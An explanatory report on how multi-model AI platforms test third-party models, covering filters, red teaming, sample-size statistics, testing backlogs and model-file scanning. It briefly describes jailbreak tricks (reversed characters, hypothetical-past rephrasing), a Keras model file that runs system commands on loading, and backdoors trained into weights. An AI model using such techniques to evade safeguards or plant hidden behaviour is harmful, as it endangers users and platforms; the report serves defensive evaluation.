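# Safety testing on platforms that offer many third-party AI models

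## What is a multi-model platform, and what does testing a model involve?

A multi-model platform gives customers access to AI models from many developers. For instance, a company building a support assistant can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others in the model catalogue on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Other services forward requests to the companies that run the models, and some finished products, especially coding assistants, let users pick a model from a menu.

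Most of these models come from outside the platform. The model developer, the company or group that trained the model, decides when to release it. The platform then decides whether to list the model, which means making it available to customers, and how much to learn about its behaviour first. Models differ a good deal in how readily they give dangerous instructions, write abuse or produce insecure code. Testing for these behaviours takes work, and someone has to repeat much of it for each new model.

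### Three kinds of platform

What a platform can test, and what it can fix, depends mostly on whose machines the model runs on.

The company running a cloud catalogue such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock usually holds a copy of each model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) and runs the model on its own servers. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the developer delivers the model to Bedrock, and the Bedrock team copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access. This arrangement lets a platform scan the model's files, test the model privately before any customer uses it, filter its inputs and outputs, and withdraw it.

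The degree of control varies even within one catalogue. Microsoft offers many Foundry models as "serverless" deployments, where it hosts the model and applies a default filter for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content. Customers can switch that filter off for an individual deployment, though they need Microsoft's approval to do so for models that Microsoft sells under its own terms. If they reach the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, they get no filtering unless they add it themselves. The other option, "managed compute", puts the model's weights on virtual machines dedicated to the customer, who has to connect the filter.

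A cloud company also does not necessarily run every model in its catalogue. Foundry lists Anthropic's Claude models with two hosting options, one on Microsoft's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service in both cases, and its safety systems flag content for its own staff to review. Microsoft's role with these models is therefore closer to selling access than to running them.

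A gateway forwards every request to a provider, a company that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives customers a single account for all the models it offers. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Providers* listed 67 providers, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, so a request can cross two platforms before it reaches a model. A pure gateway never holds the weights, so it cannot scan the file and has to rely on the provider to say which version is running. But it handles the text in both directions, can refuse to forward a request, and can send test prompts to any model on its list, much as a customer could.

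What a gateway does with the text depends on choices made by its operator and its customers. By default, OpenRouter keeps only metadata, such as token counts and response times. It screens requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through and may keep what it flags; some endpoints also retain text to prevent abuse. Organisations can add lists of permitted models and providers, pattern-matching for known manipulation attempts, and blocks on particular words, but none of these takes effect until an administrator assigns it. Cloudflare, a network company with a competing gateway, offers more extensive screening. Its *Guardrails* describes a proxy that evaluates both prompts and responses for harmful content, whichever developer's model is answering.

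GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, lets users choose from a menu of models. It hosts some of them and forwards requests for others to outside companies. OpenAI's models run on OpenAI's servers and on Azure, while Claude models run on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's servers. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anybody can download its trained parameters, so GitHub and Microsoft host it on infrastructure they manage and send no customer prompts to Moonshot. Whoever hosts the model, GitHub controls what goes into the prompt, which filters apply and what the user sees.

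Copilot also offers automatic routing, in which the platform rather than the user picks the model that answers each request. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that the "Auto" setting bases its choice on system health and availability and, in some versions, the difficulty of the task; on individual plans it may pick models that GitHub is still evaluating, unless the user opts out. The interface shows afterwards which model answered. This complicates testing, because someone who checked their work with one model on Monday may get answers from another on Tuesday.

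### How many models there are

Catalogue sizes are hard to determine. Microsoft's documentation gives an undated figure of more than 1,900 models for Foundry, but Arenas (2025), writing for Microsoft that November, put the number at over 11,000. The counter on Microsoft's public catalogue page, *All AI models*, stood at 11,251 at around the same time, and in August 2026 Microsoft was still advertising "11K+". None of these pages defines what it counts. The documentation mentions hundreds of open models from Hugging Face, a public repository that hosts over three million. The larger total may include thousands of these, which would explain most of the gap, but this is a guess.

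An AWS executive told the trade magazine CRN that Bedrock had "over a hundred models" (Haranas, 12 October 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). In November 2026, AWS's *Models at a glance* listed 138 names from 19 developers, although its introduction gives the total as "hundreds". That total may include a separate section with over 100 additional models, which customers deploy to their own endpoints, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*.

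OpenRouter said in November 2026 that it offered more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. A provider is a company that runs models, whether or not it has trained any. Copilot offered far fewer, with 22 models in May 2026 and 26 in July, counting a faster mode of one Claude model as a separate entry.

Testers can't estimate their workload from these totals, because some models need fewer tests than others. Of Bedrock's 138 entries, ten are embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers for search and never write a reply. Another sixteen are from the image company Stability AI, and most of those perform a single editing operation, such as Erase Object or Remove Background. Embedding models and editing tools need some checking, but testers don't have to check whether they will write bomb-making instructions.

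### One request, from customer to model and back

Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes what happens after a programmer types a comment asking Copilot for a function, such as one that looks up a user in a database.

1. Copilot bundles the comment with context: the code around the cursor, the file's name and type, neighbouring open tabs. The model will read the whole bundle.
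2. The bundle goes to a proxy server in GitHub's part of Azure, which blocks attempts to manipulate the system. This is the first filter.
3. A second filter looks for hate speech, other offensive material and personal data.
4. The model generates code. Whoever hosts the model can also test it at this point, with nothing else in the way.
5. On the way back, the content filter runs again and the proxy checks the code for common flaws, such as openings for SQL injection, where an attacker smuggles commands into a database query. Administrators can also block suggestions longer than about 150 characters that closely match public code.
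6. Copilot shows the programmer what passed, and truncates or discards what failed. A test that sends prompts in at step 1 and reads the results here measures the whole product.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a similar process with fewer steps. The customer's chosen policies check the input in parallel. If any policy blocks the input, Bedrock sends the customer's application a prepared message and discards the model's output. Otherwise the policies check the response, and Bedrock returns it unchanged, masks the sensitive parts or replaces it. The filters run on models that AWS updates from time to time without any action by the customer, so AWS advises customers to keep testing their set-up.

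A request goes through more steps when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as a web search or a company database. Microsoft distinguishes four places for a filter: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The filters on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the model's, so customers who configure a model carefully can lose those settings when they build an agent on it. In Microsoft's example, a model has a violence filter on input and output, but its agent has a different one with nothing set for tools, so the agent's tool traffic isn't scanned.

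### The vocabulary of testing

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Pamela Fox (2025) of Microsoft describes a small experiment on a chatbot that answers questions about products in a fictional outdoor shop. She ran the chatbot on three different models and used an automated tool to try to make each one misbehave.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Attackers rarely ask for harmful content directly. In Microsoft's example, a model that refuses a plain question about how to loot a bank may answer the same question when its characters are reversed. One of Fox's more effective tricks was to rephrase a request as a question about a hypothetical past. Asked about explosive devices this way, the chatbot described a duffel bag for carrying the ingredients.

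Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour being tested for. Fox measured 0% with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 2% with Meta's llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b, a small model described as "neutrally-aligned". The hermes3:3b figure comes from only 56 attempts, 7 of which succeeded. If the attempts are treated as independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of attacks. With hermes3:3b, 2 of 24 simple attacks succeeded, compared with 3 of 16 of the most elaborate ones. By subject, 5 of 16 attempts on self-harm succeeded, compared with none of 16 on hate and unfairness. Attack success rates from two platforms are therefore not comparable if the platforms used different sets of attacks.

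In large tests, a judge model usually decides whether an attack succeeded by labelling the tested model's outputs as acceptable or harmful. Some of these labels are debatable. When Fox's tool asked how to make a gun from carbon fibre, the chatbot recommended a GPS device, said it was unsuitable for building a gun, and advised against using the shop's trekking poles. The judge marked this as a successful attack because the chatbot had tried to help. In a run of 56 attempts, changing one disputed label moves the success rate by almost two percentage points. Microsoft warns that its tool can produce false positives and recommends that people review the results before acting on them.

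A content filter is a separate classifier that screens prompts or outputs, regardless of the model. Fox's gpt-4o-mini ran with a filter that caught many of the attacks. When it did, the chatbot replied only that the message had been flagged.

Responsible-AI evaluation is broader than red teaming. It systematically measures harmful, unfair or unsafe behaviour against a written policy, and much of that behaviour occurs without an attacker. If the policy requires equal treatment of job applicants, a tester might send a model a thousand pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and count how often the recommendations differ. Red teaming would probably miss such differences because it only simulates hostile users.

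### File, model and application

When a platform describes a model as "checked" or "safe", it may be answering any of three questions.

One test checks whether a model's file is safe to load. Weights are distributed as files, and some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A scanner can look for such code without prompting the model, so a clean scan gives no information about how the model behaves. The risk falls on whoever loads the file, either the cloud company or a customer who downloads an open-weight model.

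Red teaming and responsible-AI evaluation test whether the model behaves acceptably, with prompts sent as directly to the model as possible. These tests don't show whether the finished application behaves acceptably, because an application adds instructions, data, tools and filters, any of which can improve or worsen the result.

Fox's 0% shows how easy it is to confuse the last two. That score is for gpt-4o-mini, the content filter and the shop's chatbot combined, while the two weaker performers ran without that filter on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Fox expected gpt-4o-mini's training to keep its score at 0% even without the filter, but she did not test this. Hermes also kept working the shop's products into its harmful answers, a serious problem for a retailer that a test of the model alone could not have revealed.

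A catalogue that hosts the weights can test both the file and the model, while a gateway can test only the model. Neither can do much to test the application, since each customer builds a different one, usually after the platform has listed the model. GitHub owns both the application and the list of models, but it still tells customers to conduct their own evaluations before they enable Kimi K2.7 Code.

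## How much testing does a steady stream of new models require?

OpenRouter added about one new model a day in April 2026. Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,500 models a day over the first seven months of the year, while GitHub retired about three Copilot models a month and added others. Even at Copilot's pace, testers have a lot of work, because each model needs many tests and one test can take thousands of prompts.

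### How often new models arrive

OpenRouter's model list of 7 May 2026 has 43 entries dated April. According to OpenRouter's documentation, the dates show when the platform added each model, which is not necessarily when the model was released. Eight of the entries are aliases, such as "Claude Opus Latest", which redirect to the newest model in a family. One is a router, and two are free versions of models that OpenRouter also sells. That leaves 32 distinct models. The number added in April may be higher, because the list omits any that OpenRouter removed before 7 May.

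The 32 models averaged about one a day, but they arrived on only 13 days. OpenRouter added none from 8 to 15 April, then twelve in the five working days from 20 April, and another twelve in the last four days of the month.

A raw count of new entries can also exaggerate the work. On 11 October 2026, the newest 20 entries on OpenRouter's *Models* page all dated from 6 to 9 October, or five a day. But eleven were speech models from one company, ElevenLabs, including several older versions. Six were decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. Only two were general-purpose models that write text, StepFun's Step 5 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The last was a second listing of Haiku, for batch jobs.

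Hugging Face gains far more than one model a day. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* puts the number of public models at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, a net gain of about 75,000 a month. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 models on 28 February, which is consistent with those figures.

Most of these models will never matter to a platform. Many are derivatives, which are existing models that someone has retrained, compressed or converted. Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone grew by 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face's mid-year report, as quoted by Constellation Research. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) had put that share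 at about half. New uploads can't explain such a large jump, so the two figures probably use different counting methods.

Notable releases are much rarer. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 on Hugging Face between 16 June and 14 July, or about one every two days. Some companies nevertheless release about one model a day. According to The AI Wire, the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA each released more than 200 open models in the first seven months of 2026.

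The rate for the large cloud catalogues is harder to establish. If the "11K+" that Microsoft advertised for Foundry in August 2026 was up to date, the catalogue had grown by fewer than 750 models since the count of 11,251 about nine months earlier. That is a net increase of under three a day, and the real figure could be close to zero. Cloudflare runs a smaller catalogue on its own servers and announces additions in a changelog. One announcement in the changelog that includes *GLM-5.2 now available on Workers AI* covers English and Spanish voice models from Deepgram and a language model from IBM. So additions come in batches here too, and neither company's figures show that models are added "daily".

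### How quickly models leave

Copilot offers few models but replaces them quickly. In May 2026 it offered 22, and GitHub listed another 18 that it had retired or was about to retire, with dates from 23 October 2025 to 1 May 2026. Eight of those 18 had the same retirement date. At that rate, if the number on offer had stayed at 22, the average model would have lasted between seven and eight months.

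Retirements make test results obsolete. A customer who had tested GPT-5.1-Codex could no longer choose it after 1 April, and GitHub's suggested replacement, GPT-5.3-Codex, was a different model. The old results were still of some use for Goldeneye, a model fine-tuned from GPT-5.1-Codex that stayed on the menu, but fine-tuning is further training and can change how a model behaves, so Goldeneye needed its own tests. Replacements can also be less settled than the models they replace. GitHub retired Gemini 3 Pro in March and recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still a public preview in May.

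### Why one release needs many tests

A release often includes several models. On 24 April, OpenRouter added DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Flash has about a sixth as many parameters as Pro, and a good test result for one is weak evidence about the other. Three days later, OpenRouter added five Qwen models at once.

Each model may also need testing at more than one setting. Many current models can "reason", meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers can often choose how much reasoning to allow. Of the 32 models from April, 28 had a reasoning control. Tencent's Hy3 preview, for example, lets customers set reasoning to disabled, low or high. A model might refuse a request at one level and comply at another, so testing Hy3 preview only at its default level would leave two levels unchecked.

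The types of input a model accepts and the tools it can call add to the testing required. Nineteen of the 32 models accepted images, ten accepted video and two accepted audio. A model that refuses a typed instruction may follow the same instruction when an attacker puts it in a picture. Thirty of the models could call tools. A model with tools can do harm through its actions as well as its text, for example by deleting a file or sending customer data to the wrong address. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) argues that evaluations of individual models are less effective for such systems, because the risk increasingly depends on how people combine models, tools and permissions.

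Models vary widely in the languages they support. ElevenLabs advertises more than 90 languages for its Eleven v4 speech model. A tester who works only in English would miss a model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean.

Customers also write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A system prompt can make a model stricter or more compliant. The platform can test a few typical ones, but it can't foresee what thousands of customers will write.

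Finally, the model behind a name can change after the test. An alias such as "Claude Opus Latest" points to a different model whenever Anthropic releases a new Opus. Microsoft-Decision-1, one of the October additions, has no fixed version. According to OpenRouter, its weights "are updated continually" while the interface stays the same, so the version a platform tests may be gone the following week.

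### How many prompts one test needs

If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests that a tester sends it, the result limits how often the model can plausibly fail, but it doesn't show that the model always refuses.

Let p be the model's true failure rate and n the number of prompts. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

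(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Fox's result for hermes3:3b is based on 56 prompts, and that many without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 5%.

If one of the 3,000 responses is harmful, the bound rises to about 0.16%. A tester who expects one failure needs about 4,700 prompts to bring the bound down to 0.1%. Even that rate is not very low for a busy service, because a model that fails that often will produce about 100 harmful responses to 100,000 requests of the kind tested.

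The 3,000 prompts cover one kind of harm, in one language, at one setting. A modest, illustrative expansion to ten harm categories, five languages and three reasoning settings would make 150 combinations. At 3,000 prompts each, that is 450,000 responses for a single model. Testing each combination with and without tools, and under two system prompts, would bring the total to 1.8 million.

Whether anybody needs 450,000 responses depends on what the tester wants to claim:

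- If the claim is only that the model's average failure rate across all 150 combinations is below 0.1%, then 3,000 prompts are enough, with 20 for each combination. But 20 clean responses only rule out failure rates above about 14%, so the model could be quite bad in one language without the tester noticing.
- If the claim is about each combination taken singly, the tester needs the full 450,000.
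- If the tester wants to be 95% sure that all 150 rates are below 0.1% at the same time, even that is too few. A model that failed at exactly 0.1% everywhere would still pass seven or eight of the 150 tests by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of error among the 150 tests, which raises the requirement to about 8,000 prompts each, or 1.2 million in total.

### Why adversarial prompts weaken the guarantee

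The rule of three requires independent trials, but red-team prompts are rarely independent because testers usually produce them from templates. For example, they might apply each of 30 ways of disguising a request to 100 harmful topics, which makes 3,000 prompts. A model that refuses a disguised request on one topic will probably refuse requests disguised the same way on most of the others, so the hundredth prompt from a template provides much less information than the first.

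Survey statisticians' standard correction for clustered samples like this is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 100 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With a ρ of 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about 10%. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, because every result is the same.

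A worse problem, which no correction can fix, is that the bound assumes users draw their prompts at random from the same pool as the test prompts. Ordinary users might come close to doing this, but attackers change their approach after each refusal and keep whatever works. Even without adapting, someone who tries 1,000 independent prompts against a model with a 0.1% failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one success. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works reliably, others can copy it.

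A clean result also doesn't show that a model resists techniques the testers left out. A suite of 450,000 prompts that didn't include the hypothetical-past trick from Fox's experiment could still have missed that weakness. For adversarial testing, 3/n is therefore best read as the lowest bound that a clean result could justify. Adding more kinds of attack will usually improve the evidence more than adding prompts of the same kind.

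### What the responses cost

Generating the responses is often the cheap part. Models charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Assume that each prompt and each response is 500 tokens long. At the prices that OpenRouter listed in May 2026, 450,000 responses would have cost:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Total for 450,000 responses |
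|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | about $95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 | $6,750 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30 | $180 | $47,250 |

Reasoning can raise these totals sharply because the intermediate steps usually count as output. If GPT-5.5 Pro produced 5,000 tokens per response instead of 500, the bill would be about $412,000. Using a judge model to label the responses adds comparatively little. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost $0.25 per million input tokens, so it could have processed all 450,000 short exchanges for about $113, plus a small charge for the labels.

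Human review costs far more than running the cheaper models in the table. At 30 seconds per response, reading them all would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and cost $187,500 at an assumed $50 an hour. Reading a random 1% would take about a week. People therefore check samples and disputed labels, and rely on the judge model for the rest.

These sums leave out the most skilled work, which is deciding what counts as harmful, inventing new attacks, building test environments for tools, and judging whether a failure is serious. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this work much.

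### How a backlog grows

Suppose ten new models arrive each week and a thorough test takes one team two weeks. Both numbers are illustrative, though ten a week isn't far above OpenRouter's April average of seven or eight. Testing each week's models would take 20 team-weeks of work, so the platform would need 20 teams to keep up.

With eight teams, the platform finishes four models a week, and the queue grows by six each week. After three months, 78 models are waiting. If the teams take them in order, a model that arrives then will wait nearly 20 weeks for testing to start. After about five months, the wait is longer than the seven or eight months that an average model stayed on Copilot's menu. The platform would then retire some models before their testing began.

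Eight teams can test ten models a week only if they either cut the average test to four working days or test four models fully and spend almost no time on the other six. Automated red teaming is one way to shorten the tests. The same calculation applies to every other platform that lists these models, and the platforms may be repeating one another's work.

Testing is harder to keep up with when models arrive in bursts. Suppose a platform had OpenRouter's April arrivals and enough teams to test eight models a week, slightly more than arrived in an average week. Its teams would have run short of work in the first half of the month. They would then have received 24 models in eleven days and begun May with at least eight still waiting.

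Customers don't wait for new models to be tested before using them. OpenRouter was showing 6.75 trillion tokens of traffic for Step 5 Preview three days after listing it. A two-week test that began on the day of listing would have had eleven days left.

### How much testing a large company does

Microsoft publishes some of the few figures that allow a comparison with real capacity. Its AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and more than 100 in 2025, according to the next report. That is an increase of about half in a year, to roughly two operations a week. These counts don't show how long each operation took or how many people worked on it, so they can't confirm or refute the two team-weeks assumed above.

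Microsoft also completed nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. This is a different kind of work, in which reviewers check whether a feature or product meets the company's Responsible AI Standard, partly using measurements from a central testing platform. In addition, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, over 30% of which involved agents.

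Most of this effort went into Microsoft's own products rather than other companies' models in its catalogue. But in 2024, Microsoft's reviews and red teaming also covered every flagship model that it added to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, and every release of its own Phi models. About 30% of the later Sensitive Use cases also came from staff who build custom systems for customers. Neither group provides much evidence about testing of the thousands of other models in Foundry.

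At April's rate, OpenRouter would add about 380 distinct models in a year. Microsoft's red team could have tested roughly a quarter of that number in 2025 if it had dropped all its other work and run one operation per model. At the same pace, testing Foundry's 11,251 entries would take more than a century. Many of those entries probably don't need a full red-team operation, but someone has to decide which ones do.

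## What do platforms check before they offer a model?

For the most part, Microsoft evaluates the Foundry models that it sells itself and leaves the rest, by far the larger group, to their developers and customers. GitHub says it reviews every new Copilot model. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code. Amazon's Bedrock documents mostly cover what customers should test.

The table compares what these companies state. "Not stated" means the company's documents (or, for Hugging Face, two academic studies of its security) describe no such check on third-party models. The company may still run one.

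| Check | Foundry: sold by Microsoft | Foundry: partners and community | GitHub Copilot | Amazon Bedrock | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | "Highest-visibility" models | "Highest-visibility" models | Not stated | Not stated | Every upload |
| Behavioural tests | Yes, under Microsoft's Responsible AI standards | Not by Microsoft | Yes, for quality and seven kinds of risk | Not stated | Not stated |
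| Red teaming | Some prominent models | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Default filter | Yes, on serverless language models | Yes, on serverless language models; no, on managed compute | "When enabled" | Optional guardrails; AWS may also screen for abuse | Not stated |
| Published results | Model documentation and transparency reports | The provider's own model card | Methods, but no safety scores | Not stated | Scan result for each file |
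| Who is told to test | Customers | Customers | Customers, for Kimi K2.7 Code and models they connect themselves | Customers | Not stated |

### Microsoft's two classes of model

Microsoft hosts "models sold directly by Azure" and sells them under its own terms, though they come from a variety of developers. In its catalogue overview, Microsoft describes these models as subject to internal review based on its Responsible AI standards. The catalogue's other class, "models from partners and community", includes Anthropic's Claude models and hundreds of open models from Hugging Face. According to the overview, the providers typically validate these models themselves.

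In a separate Transparency Note about Foundry's safety-testing tools, Microsoft stated more bluntly, as of April 2026, that all models outside the first class, including Anthropic's and those from Hugging Face, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It also advised customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations on models of every class.

This division follows the sales contract, which is a poor guide to risk. It puts Claude, one of the most capable model families in the catalogue, in the same class as models that volunteers uploaded to Hugging Face. Anthropic publishes the results of its own safety tests, but possibly nobody has tested how a little-known upload behaves. Microsoft leaves validation to the provider, and the overview says that Hugging Face creates and maintains the models in this collection. But most models on Hugging Face come from other people, and the checks it is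 known for cover files.

It is also hard to tell what Microsoft's own evaluation covers. The overview mentions documentation and transparency reports that describe each model's risks and limitations, but it doesn't list the tests or the results required to pass them. Microsoft promised "rigorous evaluation" and "extensive performance benchmarking" in a June 2026 version of the overview. Performance benchmarks usually measure how well a model does a task, so they may add little to the safety evidence.

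The "not evaluated" sentence in the April Transparency Note may no longer be accurate. In May, Microsoft still called the partner and community models "Non-Microsoft Products", and the June overview kept both classes. The overview had no equivalent sentence, but it is a different document, so the omission doesn't show that Microsoft had withdrawn the claim. Also in June, Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry, hosted on Azure. Microsoft may have evaluated Claude before that launch. If it did, the sentence is out of date for the best-known models it mentions, though probably not for the thousands of others.

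Customers who follow the advice to test can use the tool described in the Transparency Note. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned for the purpose, attacks the customer's application, and a second copy labels the severity of the responses. Microsoft says the tool works best in English. The tool's hate and unfairness test covers some groups defined by gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity or nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. A company checking whether its recruitment assistant treats disabled applicants fairly would have to write its own test.

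Microsoft checked the labels against human judgement. For each kind of risk, people and the judge model both scored 500 English texts, 250 generated images and 250 exchanges that mixed text and images, on a severity scale from 0 to 7. They agreed often on sexual content and self-harm, and less often on violence and on hate and unfairness. The loosest of Microsoft's three measures counted scores within two levels as a match, but two labellers who chose levels at random would match 53% of the time by that measure. None of the texts was a multi-turn conversation, which is how people use most chatbots. Microsoft advises customers to involve human reviewers and not to rely on the tool alone.

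### What a scan of the file can find

Microsoft also runs security scans, which are separate from its evaluations of behaviour. *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, written before the catalogue took its present name, describes four scans that Microsoft runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release. Microsoft doesn't define that group, but a mark on a model's catalogue page shows whether it has been scanned.

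1. **Malware.** The first scan looks for malicious code inside the model's files. In a pickle file, such code can call almost any function on the computer, including one that gives an attacker remote control. A scanner can list the functions that a file would call without opening the file in the normal way.
2. **Vulnerabilities.** The second scan looks for files that exploit flaws in the software that loads them. Security researchers register known flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. Microsoft says that it also looks for "zero-day" flaws, which are not yet publicly known, but it doesn't explain how.
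3. **Backdoors.** The third scan looks for signs that someone has interfered with the model on its way to the platform. Microsoft's two examples are models that run arbitrary code and models that make network calls.
4. **Tampering.** The last scan analyses the model's layers and tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold its weights, for signs of alteration or corruption.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw of the kind the second scan is meant to catch. Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, saves a model's structure as JSON, a plain data format that many people assumed could not carry an attack. The researchers wrote a file that listed a Python function for running system commands as one of the model's layers, and Keras ran the command while loading the model. Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw, which is now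 listed as CVE-2025-1550. A scanner that relied on a list of known flaws could not have found it before the researchers reported it.

A model can pass all four scans and still behave badly. Someone could fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then upload it under a new name. The file would contain no malicious code and exploit no flaw. Its layers would be intact, and because it is openly a new model, there would be no original for it to match. The scans would not distinguish it from a model that refuses every such request. They would also miss a model that rejects job applicants with foreign names or writes insecure code, because these tendencies are spread across millions or billions of ordinary-looking numbers and only show up when somebody runs the model.

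The word "backdoor" can mislead here because AI researchers also use it for behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays hidden until triggered. For example, a coding model might write sound code until a particular company's name appears in the prompt. Microsoft's examples of backdoors both concern software, so the third scan may well miss a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

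Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect all malicious action, and it advises customers to decide whether to trust a model mainly by how much they trust its provider. For a few especially prominent models, such as DeepSeek R1, it also had experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system before release. When Microsoft wrote the post, the catalogue did not mark which models had received this extra scrutiny.

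The post also makes the outdated claim that Microsoft hosts its whole AI platform on its own servers, with no connection to the companies that made the models. Anthropic operates the platform's Claude service and runs some Claude models only on its own infrastructure. Microsoft doesn't have those models' files to scan, so it presumably relies on Anthropic's own security for them.

### Scanning on model hubs

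Many of the open models in cloud catalogues come from hubs, public sites where people upload model files for others to download. Two studies comparing the security of these hubs both found that only Hugging Face documented systematic automated scanning.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) covers Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Digregorio and colleagues studied Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Both teams relied on the hubs' documentation, so a hub that scans files without announcing it would look the same as one that doesn't scan. Neither team examined Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud catalogues.

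Hugging Face scans files each time someone uploads them. One program, ClamAV, checks for known malware, and another lists suspicious functions in pickle files. A third looks for passwords and access keys left in by mistake. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also run their own scanners. The site shows the results beside the files. Hugging Face gives some organisations a "verified" badge, which confirms who they are but doesn't mean that anyone has audited their models.

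OpenMMLab's maintainers instead review every contribution by hand. Siddiq and colleagues found only 16 repositories there, so the method would not work for a hub the size of Hugging Face.

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each repository holds one model, nearly 4% of the models were flagged. Most of the issues are probably not attacks. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring.

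Scans can raise many false alarms. Siddiq and colleagues ran YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns, on repositories whose models come with custom code. It flagged about 7% of these repositories on Hugging Face, but 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. A platform that blocked every flagged model would therefore reject many harmless ones, but reviewing them all would require staff.

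Scanners also miss real attacks. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and in Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving and sharing models. All six let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who loaded a malicious file. The team tested Hugging Face's scanners on files that exploited the flaws and concluded that an attacker could distribute such files there undetected. The developers of both libraries have since released fixes, but people who haven't updated are still vulnerable.

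Another risk is code that a model openly requires. Between 2% and 4% of models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG require the user to run Python files supplied by the uploader, usually because the model has an unusual design. The user has to turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code", and the files then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. None of the five hubs in Siddiq and colleagues' study provided a comprehensive sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage such code can do.

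Customers who use a model through a cloud catalogue are better protected from this kind of attack, because the model runs on the platform's machines. Microsoft says it runs models in isolated virtual machines and doesn't assume they are safe.

### How GitHub tests models for Copilot

GitHub has published more about its testing than the other companies here. Its most detailed account dates from late 2024, when it had just added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two OpenAI models to Copilot. At that time GitHub ran more than 4,000 offline tests, meaning tests it completes before changing anything for customers.

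GitHub's coding tests use about 100 software projects that pass their own automated checks. GitHub alters the code so that the checks fail, then tests whether the new model can make them pass again. To test models for Copilot's chat feature, GitHub uses over 1,000 technical questions. Software marks the simple ones, such as true-or-false questions, and a judge model marks the more complex answers. GitHub regularly audits the judge model because keeping its marks consistent with those of human reviewers is difficult.

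GitHub also moves some of its employees to the new model before customers get it. After launch, it repeats the offline tests every day on the models in use. If results get worse, staff look for the cause and sometimes rewrite the prompts that Copilot sends. Daily tests are useful because, as with OpenRouter's aliases, the model behind a name can change. They are also fairly easy to run, since for code completion GitHub can switch models at a proxy server without altering the product.

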